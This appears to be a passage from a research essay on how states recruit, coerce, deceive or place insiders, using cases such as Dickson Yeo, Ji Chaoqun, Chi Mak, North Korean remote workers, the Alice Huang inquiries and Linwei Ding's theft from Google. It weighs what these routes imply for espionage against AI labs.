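The conviction data suggest that coercion is uncommon, though the evidence is less clear for Europe than for America. In Herbig's study, coercion was not the main motive of any American who began spying after 1979. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half of them received money and that some were coerced, often with threats, but it doesn't say how many. Estonia accounted for 19 of the 70, so the sample is weighted towards a country whose residents often cross a border that the FSB controls. No state forced an employee to steal his company's technology in any of the cases described above.

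These figures probably miss some coerced people. Someone who reports a threat before doing anything has committed no crime. Since 2022, Estonia has posted notices at its border asking people whom Russia has approached to contact KAPO, and Fitzwilliam (2024), in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies*, reports that several have done so. According to the SBU, Ukrainian law frees such people from criminal liability if they report voluntarily and have not carried out the task. Governments also choose not to prosecute some cases. Estonia expelled Matlak and handed him to the Ukrainian authorities, so he is not among its convictions. A Swedish expert told Fitzwilliam that his country sometimes thought it safer not to prosecute, because the defence would have received copies of secret evidence.

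American spies are also an unusual sample for this purpose. Most worked for the government, where people with security clearances often face limits on travel to hostile countries, while an AI researcher can usually fly home to see his parents without asking permission. Herbig's figures for main motive could also miss coercion in cases where a foreign service first threatened someone and then paid him.

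But court cases are also biased toward revealing coercion, because a defendant who can say he acted out of fear for his family may get a shorter sentence. If coercion were common among the people American prosecutors caught, more of them should have claimed it. Coercion could still be common overall, but only if coerced spies are much less likely than paid ones to end up in court.

Security services could test that supposition with records they already hold, by comparing motives in cases that ended in conviction with motives in cases that ended in expulsion, a deal or no action. If threats featured in a much larger share of the second group, that would mean the courts are filtering out coerced people. Similar shares would suggest that coercion is rare, at least among people the authorities find. An intelligence service's own files, opened by a defector or a change of regime, would be better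 evidence, because they would include sources nobody caught and might record how officers recruited them.

The useful evidence about coercion at technology companies would come from staff. Several AI labs could give employees a confidential way to report threats, with a promise of legal help and no effect on their jobs. If coercion were common but hidden, reports should then arrive, mostly from people with relatives or travel plans in a few countries. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, since frightened employees may not trust the promise. Fitzwilliam does not say how many of those who came forward in Estonia had been threatened and how many had only received an offer.

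Until someone publishes such figures, coercion is best treated as a minor route overall but a more serious risk for a minority of employees. The risk of coercion by Russia may be growing. A KAPO official told The Washington Times (2026) that Russian operatives had returned to KGB-style tactics since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### Reliability, and the single demand

As Burkett warned, coerced sources tend to do the minimum. An officer has trouble telling whether such a source is holding back or has nothing more to give. The officer's hold on the source may weaken if the relatives emigrate or the visitor gets home. The source also always has a reason to confess to his own side, which could then feed the officer false information. KAPO's findings partly match this account. It reports that the Border Service's recruits often send in trivial or publicly available information, but it also blames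 the officers, who pass these reports upwards to look effective and often keep some of the money meant for informants.

Metsavas is a strong counterexample. The Moscow Times' *Two Estonians Convicted of Spying for Russia* (2019) reports that prosecutors suspected him of passing secrets for more than ten years, and Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019) calls the damage to Estonia's security severe by all accounts. One explanation is that the threat changes once a person has complied. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway that handlers can use what recruits have already done against them. After his first delivery, an officer in Metsavas's position would have had as much to fear from an Estonian court as from the original accusation. Offering leniency to people who report early is meant to bring them forward before they hand anything over.

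A coerced employee's reliability matters much less when the service wants one thing and can check it. A researcher who describes a training method might leave out the step that makes it work, and the officer might not notice for months. An administrator who hands over a password has less room to deceive, because someone can try it within minutes. Vasilev was also given a single task that the FSB could check, and he has since said that the FSB no longer needs him now that he is in prison.

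Such a demand still works only if the victim stays silent until the theft is finished, and how long that takes depends on what is being stolen. A thief can take a short document before the employee has decided whom to tell. Copying model weights may take much longer, and a company that learns of the threat in the meantime can cancel the password.

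## Sources who do not know whom they are helping

An unwitting source gives information or influence to a state without knowing that the state receives it. He may believe he is writing for a consultancy or confiding in a girlfriend. A recruited source knows his employer would forbid what he is doing, even if he has been misled about who receives the information, as Bergersen was.

An employee who thinks he is advising a business, when he is really helping an intelligence service, sees no threat to report and has no guilt to hide. But he is hard to direct, because the service can't ask him for a particular secret file without making him wonder who wants it. He may also tell colleagues about the work, since he sees nothing wrong with it. He can supply opinion, background and gossip without becoming suspicious, and services usually elicit these through ordinary conversation or paid consulting.

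### Dickson Yeo's consultancy

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student also known as Dickson, pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting in the United States as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which he signed, says Chinese intelligence first approached him under a cover story too. After he gave a talk on Southeast Asian politics in Beijing in 2015, people claiming to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. Yeo refused but kept working for the operatives.

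The operatives wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". In a hotel room in China, one of them asked for material on the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war. The reports described in Yeo's plea covered other subjects.

Yeo found Americans easily. In 2018 an operative told him to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. He gave it the name of a prominent American consulting firm, and later told investigators that more than 400 people had sent CVs, 90% of them military or government personnel with security clearances. He forwarded the CVs he thought would interest the operative. He also looked for targets on a professional networking site, whose algorithm then kept suggesting more.

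Yeo then got to know them so that he could assess them for recruitment, while they thought of him as a friendly client. His handlers advised him to find out whether a target disliked his job, was short of money or had children to support. A civilian on the F-35B fighter programme told Yeo about his financial troubles. An army officer at the Pentagon said his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him, and a State Department employee was unhappy at work and worried about money.

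Yeo then commissioned reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. The officer wrote one on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it into the officer's wife's bank account. The State Department employee received $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving member of the US cabinet. The civilian who worked on the F-35 wrote about the geopolitical implications of Japan buying the aircraft. A think tank might publish on any of these subjects, so the requests were easy to accept.

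The next request would have been much harder to pass off as consulting. An operative told Yeo to get classified material from the officer and promised him more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source of information. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask the officer for the material and reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. American agents arrested him after he landed, so nobody knows how the officer would have answered. Yeo was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

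### The websites seized in 2026

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 internet domains whose operators had allegedly used similar methods. According to the Justice Department's summary of an affidavit, the operators began creating fake consulting companies in November 2023 and advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on sites including Upwork and Wellfound. They wanted current or former government and military staff to advise unspecified clients. The companies used invented people, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the work look legitimate and may have discouraged recruits from asking anyone about it. The operators paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed for "exclusive" or "insider" information.

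The evidence of a state's role is weaker here than in Yeo's case, because he admitted it and these operators deny that any government was involved. The broadcaster KVIA reports that the FBI believes they acted for China "wittingly or unwittingly", so some of the people running the scheme may not have known whom they were helping either. It is unclear whether any recruit handed over classified material. Ky Free Press reports that China's embassy in Washington called the allegation entirely fabricated. It also says that in March 2025 Reuters described a similar network aimed at federal employees who had recently lost their jobs.

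### Where a witting choice begins

*FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the people targeted as "unwitting Americans". That description fits someone who answers an advertisement and summarises the news, but it is less accurate for someone who has supplied insider reports at a recruiter's request.

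A source can know that he is breaking his employer's rules long before he knows that a state is involved. The State Department employee told Yeo he was afraid of losing his pension if the department found out. He apparently did not know that Beijing was involved, but he knew he had something to hide, which puts him closer to Bergersen than to an innocent essayist. The army officer is harder to judge, because payment through a spouse's account is odd for honest work, but Yeo's plea does not record how the officer understood it.

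The source's choice is therefore best dated to the first request he knows he should refuse. The service may reveal the real customer later or never. By the time it makes that request, it may already be able to use his earlier reports against him.

Staff at an AI lab might have more trouble recognising that request. Government secrets are usually marked as classified, but a researcher's knowledge of which training experiments failed is not, and companies routinely pay outside experts for an hour's conversation. Such a conversation could start with published papers and move on to whether the lab had found them useful. The researcher could give away a valuable result before noticing the change of subject. Getting code or model weights this way would be much harder, because no ordinary client needs them for a market report.

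### Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive

A chief executive is unlikely to answer a job advertisement, but an access agent might reach him socially. US officials disagree about whether Alice Huang was an access agent. She is a Chinese citizen and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips from Nvidia. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

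Jensen Huang confirmed the relationship under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said it began in late 2024 and ended in late 2025 or early 2026. He has a security clearance, which requires him to report foreign contacts, but he said his lawyers had advised him he did not need to disclose this one. He did not tell Nvidia's board either. He also confirmed that the woman had called him for help when the Singaporean authorities detained her, and that she had asked for a job at Nvidia.

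Jensen Huang denies giving her sensitive information and says he did not believe she was a spy. US officials never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning they sometimes give to people a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes a congressman who heard his closed testimony to the House two days earlier. By this account, Huang had left his phone and other devices in the room with her but had no reason to think that "anything was done or taken".

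The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence rests on secret intelligence and mostly on unnamed officials. Early news reports said that US agencies had concluded she was an MSS asset. Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Row* says her alleged aims were to get information about advanced chips and perhaps to steer Nvidia towards giving China more access to its technology. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen a classified memo about her that spring. The New York Times reported that the memo indicated the MSS had recruited her, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said it did not definitively call her a spy sent to collect information on Huang.

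Later accounts are more cautious. On 24 November intelligence officials told congressional staff that she had been in contact with an MSS officer since at least spring 2025, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. They said they had no indication that the MSS had tasked her with collecting information on Jensen Huang, or that she had passed on anything of significant value. They said the man believed to be her husband had more extensive ties to the MSS.

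Two days later, Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return* reported that the agencies agreed on the facts but not on what they meant. The FBI thought the intelligence did not show that Alice Huang was an officer or an asset. The CIA saw no clear evidence that she held or passed sensitive national security information, but allowed that such evidence might still emerge. Other officials took the contact itself as a sign of cooperation. China denies the espionage allegations, and Reuters has been unable to reach her for comment.

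The CIA's analysis attributes her contact with the MSS to Chinese citizens' legal duty to cooperate with intelligence work. If that is right, the contact reveals little about whether she was a willing agent, because the ministry can demand the same of any Chinese businesswoman.

By Jensen Huang's account, the relationship began months before the earliest contact that officials have disclosed. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China’s Intelligence Network*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, says she posted intimate photographs of the two of them on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where anyone in her network could see them. The MSS may therefore have noticed an existing relationship and questioned her about it. Because the contact dates from "at least spring 2025", it may have begun earlier, so the evidence does not rule out a planned approach. However, it supports calling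 her only a possible access agent.

### The inquiries

Nvidia's board announced its own inquiry on 8 November. The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says a committee of independent directors would run it with outside lawyers. The company said from the start that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump intervened. He told the Senate he had resigned over a separate affair with an executive who reported to him, which broke the company's code of conduct.

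Congress was slower to get answers. In *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, Tatlow expected a first hearing on 18 November, but that day's session did not go ahead. A staff briefing on 24 November came first, followed by interviews and a public hearing in December.

| Inquiry | Question | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's board | Did a foreign intelligence service target Jensen Huang? | No public findings; the board reinstated him after US officials assured it that he posed no security risk | Hindustan Times |
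| FBI | Was Alice Huang working for Chinese intelligence? | Trump said in November that the FBI was "looking into it"; its later assessment was that existing intelligence did not show this | Business Standard |
| FBI and Justice Department | Did Megaspeed divert restricted chips to China? | The criminal investigation continues; Megaspeed denies breaking export law | CBS News |
| House committees | What did Nvidia know, and did the relationship harm security? | Members questioned Jensen Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's top lawyer the next day; Democrats plan more hearings in 2027 | WXXI News |
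| Senate Banking Committee | How did Nvidia's chips reach China? | The public hearing took place on 3 December; senators want to subpoena Nvidia's directors and the commerce secretary | WKYU |

The government also assured Nvidia that Jensen Huang was not a target of any Justice Department investigation. That assurance did not cover Alice Huang. It concerned his legal position, and an executive can be an intelligence service's unwitting source without committing a crime.

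### What such a relationship could yield

A chief executive knows about plans, customers and talks with governments, but rarely has a reason to carry chip designs around. He can also make introductions. Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare* describes Alice Huang telling a group of technology executives at a Taipei bar in June 2024 that the Nvidia chief was a great friend and that she could probably persuade him to come. She sent a text, and a photograph from that evening shows the two sitting together. An agent seen as a chief executive's friend could meet almost anyone in the industry, even if he never told her a secret.

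Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that she wanted to do government relations work for the company in China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That job would have brought her closer to Nvidia's dealings with Beijing. Jensen Huang asked his team to speak to her, but Nvidia did not hire her. She had left Megaspeed and was looking for work, so she had an ordinary reason to ask for the job.

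An executive may also know that his company or the government has become suspicious of a customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the affair continued after Jensen Huang learned of the ban. He told senators he could not recall when he learned of it or whether he discussed it with her. Early word of such a ban could help a smuggler move stock or find another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump says the FBI is investigating Jensen Huang’s affair* relays a Bloomberg report that Teter asked a senior Commerce Department official about the Megaspeed investigation and about whether the department had been involved in her detention in Singapore. The department says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and no public evidence shows that she prompted the inquiry.

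Influence on lobbying would be worth more to Beijing than most secrets, but it is very hard to prove. Jensen Huang has argued openly that the United States is stronger when its chips sell around the world, and Nvidia profits from those sales, so he had every reason to hold that view without her. Investigators would need to find something he did only because she asked, such as taking a position Nvidia had previously opposed or seeking a meeting.

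The supply of chips did not depend on the affair. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's business team managed the Megaspeed account. Many US officials consider the alleged diversion of chips a greater threat than the affair.

Technical files could have leaked through the devices he left with her, since a laptop may hold documents that its owner has never read. JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that he has returned the devices to Nvidia. When a senator asked whether the Senate could have them examined, he said he would "love to cooperate". Traces of copying or of an implant would be strong evidence of an intelligence operation. Finding none would be weaker evidence against one, because someone who reads messages on an unlocked phone may leave no trace.

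## Agents placed inside an organisation

A placed agent is already working for a state when he joins the organisation he spies on, whereas an employee whom an intelligence service approaches after he starts work is a recruited source. The service never has to ask a placed agent to betray an employer he has come to like, and his colleagues never see his behaviour change. But the service has to get him hired, and he may produce nothing for years.

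Some placed agents, often intelligence officers themselves, live under false identities. Others are students whom an intelligence service picks early and steers into a career under their own names. Some are long-term residents of the target country, often citizens, who hold ordinary jobs there. Remote workers may use stolen identities to get hired and never visit the office. It is often hard to prove that a state was directing someone before they took the job, so some well-known "placements" may be people who were recruited after they were hired.

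### Living under a false identity

Illegals are intelligence officers who live abroad without diplomatic cover, usually under false identities. In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people accused of belonging to a Russian network of illegals. Eight had long-term "deep-cover" assignments, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010). Some had allegedly spied for up to a decade. The group included four couples in the suburbs of New York, Washington and Boston, and a journalist at a Spanish-language newspaper. The court papers did not indicate how successful they had been, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *10 alleged Russian secret agents are arrested in U.S*.

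All ten defendants pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as unregistered agents of Russia, and the United States expelled them immediately, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Russian Agents Plead Guilty and Are to Be Removed*. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had stolen a secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (2024) explains that the law covers any act done in the country for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, even if the act is otherwise legal. A conviction is therefore good evidence that someone worked for a foreign government, but it does little to show what that government obtained.

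In 1988 the KGB planted a couple in West Germany who posed as Austrians and are known only by the names Andreas and Heidrun Anschlag. They later worked for the KGB's successor, the SVR. The Local's *Court jails Russian spy couple* (2013) reports that they obtained political and military secrets of NATO and the European Union before a Stuttgart court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison and her to five and a half.

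Illegals can collect information without working for the target, but Johanna Olbrich, an East German teacher, got a job inside hers. *Top-Spione im Westen* (Eichner and Schramm, 2016) prints her own account. In late 1963 a colleague asked whether the HVA, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, could use her flat for secret meetings. The next year the HVA asked her to work abroad, and in 1967 she moved to West Germany as "Sonja Lüneburg". She became secretary to a member of parliament from the FDP, a liberal party, and later to two of the party's general secretaries. One of them, Martin Bangemann, became economics minister and took her with him. She passed on photographs of many pages of files until 1985, when a forgotten handbag threatened to expose her and she returned to East Germany. A court in reunified Germany sentenced her to two and a half years in prison in 1992 and suspended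 the sentence two years later.

The HVA put her near politicians and benefited when one of her employers later became a minister. It can't have known in 1967 that this would happen. The book's editors are former officers of East Germany's security ministry who are proud of its work, so the book is a poor source on placements that produced nothing.

Agents could take longer to reach technology. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Werner Stiller*, the HVA sent Harald Gottfried west among the refugees in 1956 to target nuclear research, but it got no results until 1968 because he needed years to establish himself as a loyal West German. The website is a weak source for those dates. However, Gottfried contributed a chapter to Eichner and Schramm's book under a title that translates as "Right at the reactor".

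### A tester at Microsoft

It is unclear whether Russia sent Alexey Karetnikov to work at Microsoft. He was a Russian citizen in his twenties who entered the United States in October 2009 and, within weeks or months, became an entry-level software tester at the company's headquarters, where he worked for nine months. The authorities deported him in July 2010 for immigration violations because they had too little evidence to charge him with a crime, according to a Washington Post report carried in the Atlantic Council's *U.S. deports alleged 12th Russian spy, a former Microsoft employee*.

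Tom's Hardware's *Alleged Russian Spy Worked at Microsoft* quotes a senior law enforcement official as saying that the employee had "just set up shop" and had "obtained absolutely no information". Claburn's *Microsoft Employee From Russia Linked To Spy Ring* (2010) reports that Microsoft reviewed his activities and said he had not compromised any data or systems. His connection to the ten illegals is unclear. The Post's sources said he was detained as part of the same investigation, but CBS News' *Russian Spy #12 Worked at Microsoft* reports that officials said he was not associated with the ten. A Facebook page in his name listed an earlier job at a company that CBS connects with Russian defence and intelligence agencies. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone told him to join Microsoft.

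### Ji Chaoqun, a student with a plan

The public record is much fuller for Ji Chaoqun, whom the MSS picked before his career began. In January 2013, during Ji's last year of university in China, an MSS recruiter at a career fair asked whether he was interested in joining a "confidential unit". Ji left that August for graduate studies in electrical engineering in Chicago, and the MSS paid for his flight. On a visit home that winter, he twice met Xu Yanjun, the officer who later pursued the GE engineer. Ji told his father he had received $6,000 in cash. Investigators later found photographs on his phone that he had taken of a training manual on how to answer FBI questions and of a "top secret" MSS registration form for overseas personnel, with his name already on it.

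In August 2015, two years after Ji arrived, Xu gave him his one well-documented task. Ji bought background reports on nine people, mostly scientists born in China or Taiwan who worked on American aviation technology, and emailed them to Xu under the subject line "Midterm test questions". He received $1,000. The reports could help the MSS choose whom to approach, but they were sold commercially, so Ji did not need access to any company's secrets to get them.

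He made little progress towards getting such access. He turned down an internship at Motorola, then told Xu he had taken it. In 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve through a programme that gave immigrants with useful skills a faster route to citizenship. He did this on his own initiative and hid his MSS contacts from the Army. Two years later, after Xu's arrest, he told an FBI agent posing as an MSS officer that he planned to look for work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA once he had citizenship and a security clearance. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States* says he wanted a cybersecurity job because it would give him access to all of an agency's databases.

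A jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered agent, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army, but acquitted him of two counts of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors recommended 63 months in prison, and the judge imposed 96, citing Ji's apparent commitment to becoming a permanent sleeper agent. His lawyers called him "cannon fodder" who had passed up chances at Motorola and Qualcomm. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a service that spends only a flight and a few thousand dollars on a recruit risks little and can recruit many students like Ji even if few succeed. President Biden granted him clemency in the same 2024 exchange as Xu, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

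Ji also argued that his statements to the undercover agent were involuntary because, he said, no Chinese person could reasonably refuse to talk to the MSS. The judges rejected the argument because the agent had not coerced him. They did not have to decide how free a Chinese citizen is to refuse a real MSS officer.

### Chi Mak at Power Paragon

Unlike Ji, Chi Mak, a naturalised American born in China, already had an established career as an engineer at Power Paragon, a California company that worked for the US Navy. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), contacts in China sent him "tasking lists" in which they requested information on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarines and told him to attend seminars and put what he learned on disks. Mak and his wife copied the material, his nephew encrypted it, and his brother was to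 carry it to China. In October 2005 investigators found a disk in the brother's luggage at Los Angeles airport. The Register (2008) says the main information concerned Quiet Electric Drive, a technology for submarines.

A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of conspiracy, attempted export violations, acting as an unregistered agent and making false statements. He received a prison sentence of 24 years and five months. Investigators intercepted the disk they found, but nobody has publicly established what Mak had sent earlier. "I don't know how much damage he did to us," the judge said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sentence issued in military data case*.

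Mak is a doubtful example of placement. The judge hoped the sentence would deter China from sending agents to steal military secrets, which suggests he thought China had sent Mak. But none of the charges required proof that Mak was working for China before Power Paragon hired him. The tasking lists and the disks would look the same if China had recruited him in mid-career.

### Zatko's allegations about Twitter

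Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told a Senate committee in September 2022 that the company had employed agents of the Chinese and Indian governments. According to the Taipei Times (2022), he said he had learned roughly a week before Twitter fired him that at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) was on the payroll. He also alleged that Twitter had knowingly let India place agents on the company's staff. According to PBS, he said with "high confidence" that one of them was there to follow Twitter's negotiations with India's ruling party over new social media restrictions. Twitter disputed Zatko's account of its security.

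Senator Chuck Grassley gave some support to the claim about China when he said at the hearing that the FBI had notified Twitter of at least one Chinese agent, according to Engadget's *Twitter whistleblower says company had Chinese agent on payroll*. But an FBI warning is weaker evidence than a conviction, and Zatko's allegation doesn't establish whether the MSS recruited this person before or after Twitter hired them. The alleged arrangement with India was an unusual kind of placement because the employer knew about it. A company that wants to keep operating in a country may accept an employee it would otherwise refuse.

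Zatko also said that Twitter kept poor logs of how its staff accessed user accounts. If he was right, the company would have had trouble finding out what an agent had looked at, even after the FBI had named that agent.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places large numbers of workers in companies, mainly to collect their wages. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped its IT workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at 309 US companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, which made the work appear to come from the United States. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, and federal agents seized more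 than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

The scheme shows that a company can check an applicant's identity carefully and still hire somebody else. A criminal-record check on a stolen identity returns the real owner's record, which may be clean. The workers used each of the 68 identities at more than four companies on average, but an employer looking only at its own applicants would not notice the repetition. They also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed. This may mean that stricter vetting works, although the IRS does not explain what stopped them.

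The scheme's relevance to espionage is less clear. The revenue averages about $55,000 per company, which looks like salary income. Fortune (2025) puts the proceeds of all such North Korean schemes at up to $600 million a year. Someone who wants a salary can apply almost anywhere and accept any offer, whereas a spy may need a job at one particular company. Chapman's workers did keep a list of openings at companies they wanted to join, but the total of 309 does not show how often those companies rejected them, so it does not give the odds of getting into a chosen AI lab.

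The wage motive could also make these workers look less dangerous than they are. A worker who steals files risks losing his income, which gives him a reason not to take even files he could easily reach. But Security Boulevard's *U.S. Woman Sentenced to 8.5 Years* (2025) says some of them also stole data and planted malware, and in January 2025 the FBI warned companies about data theft and extortion by North Korean IT workers. Extortion is also a way to make money, but a worker who can copy a company's code to blackmail it could also give that code to his government.

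### Placing someone in an AI lab

The twelve years Gottfried took to become useful would be a poor fit for AI, because a service can't reliably predict which lab will lead the field a decade later. An agent who set out in 2014 on the same schedule would have become useful in 2026, but OpenAI was founded only in 2015. A service would do better to support a number of students and wait to see which of them get good jobs, which is roughly how the MSS treated Ji. Most of them would still end up in jobs of no use to the service, or lose interest once they earned far more than it paid them.

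The wait could be much shorter for a state that already has trained AI researchers willing to help it. Labs have been hiring quickly, and a new researcher has to see code, results and internal discussions to do the job. He might learn something worth stealing in his first weeks. Getting access to the model weights could take longer, because he might have to wait for a transfer or promotion that his intelligence service can't arrange.

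A stolen identity would probably not get an agent into a research team. Senior applicants have publications, as well as former supervisors and co-authors who know their faces, and an impostor would need to match all of these. The North Korean method better suits remote contractor and support jobs, some of which may come with useful credentials. A placed researcher would more likely apply under his own name with real qualifications, so an employer might find little wrong. An ordinary check of Ji's degree and criminal record would not have turned up the cash and photographs that were evidence of his ties to the MSS.

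For a single theft, recruiting an employee who already has access is usually quicker than placing an agent. Placement makes more sense for a state that wants a lab's methods year after year, because an agent who stays in the job can steal newer methods as the old ones go out of date, without the state having to approach another potential recruit.

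## How to tell a state's agent from an employee stealing for himself

An employee who copies files for a foreign intelligence service leaves much the same traces on a company's network as one who copies them for his own start-up. The difference is tasking, the instructions the service gives its agent. Both sides want to keep these instructions hidden, and one side is usually abroad. In earlier cases investigators obtained the state's side of the exchange, such as Xu Yanjun's phones or the tasking lists that Chi Mak received. Without such evidence, prosecutors have to infer a state's role from what the thief took and whom he knew. They have so far left the question open in the case of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's offices.

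The distinction matters because a service can tell an insider to take something he has no use for himself, such as a model's weights. It can also train him, as the manual on FBI questioning in Ji Chaoqun's photographs suggests, and arrange his escape. An employee stealing for himself takes what serves his own plans, improvises his methods and has to find his own customers. He can still be very valuable to a state, as A. Q. Khan was to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but the state doesn't choose what he takes.

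### Linwei Ding's second career

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs the chips in the data centres where Google trains AI models. The Wire China, which has published the fullest account of his trial, says he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In May 2022 Ding had a call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files of notes about his work to a personal account.

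According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the government's count, he took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

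Prosecutors claimed that 105 of these documents contained trade secrets, in seven categories. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds around those chips and Nvidia's, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the categories covers model weights, which would have been of little use to Ding because he wanted to sell software for running large groups of chips.

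Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,800 a month. In August, Yuan asked him to tell the company's staff about Moma, Google's internal website. Ding replied that its documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. By then he had been uploading documents for three months. Yuan's request is the closest thing to tasking in The Wire China's account, and Yuan was a businessman who wanted a briefing.

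Ding spent that winter in China. In April 2023 he and Yuan pitched a supercomputing project to three large Chinese investment firms, but none invested. At trial, prosecutors said that when investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

He then left Rongshu and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he gave a Google vice-president as a reference, using an email account he had set up himself, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

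Ding began to pursue partners linked to the Chinese state only in the autumn of 2023. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would help fund Zhisuan if MiraclePlus's head took part. He met officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university research institute. On 24 November, while still employed by Google, he told an audience of investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

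### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem on 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. A Google investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's confidential information, and the investigator closed the case. On three days that week, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to his building in California so that he would appear to be at work.

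On 29 December Google learned of the Beijing presentation. Its investigators searched Ding's older activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Less than two weeks before resigning, he had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, after swearing that he no longer had any. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

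Ding advertised his access to Google's technology from a stage, and the publicity exposed him. A founder looking for investors needs publicity, but an intelligence officer running a source inside Google would have had good reason to forbid it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves have behaved in similar ways to Ding, though less blatantly.

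### The two offences

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. The offences overlap but differ in who the thief expects will benefit.

| Element | Trade secret theft | Economic espionage | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is a trade secret: its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and it has value because it is secret | Required | Required | The jury agreed. The defence had argued that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents and that some of the information was in public patents |
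| The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received it without permission | Required | Required | His uploads were in Google's logs |
| Somebody else benefits | He means to give an economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | He intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one | Strong evidence for himself and Zhisuan, too little for the Chinese government |
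| The owner suffers | He expects the theft to injure the owner | Not required | He planned to sell a copy of Google's platform |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service sold across state or national borders | Not required | Google rents out computing on these systems |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million | |

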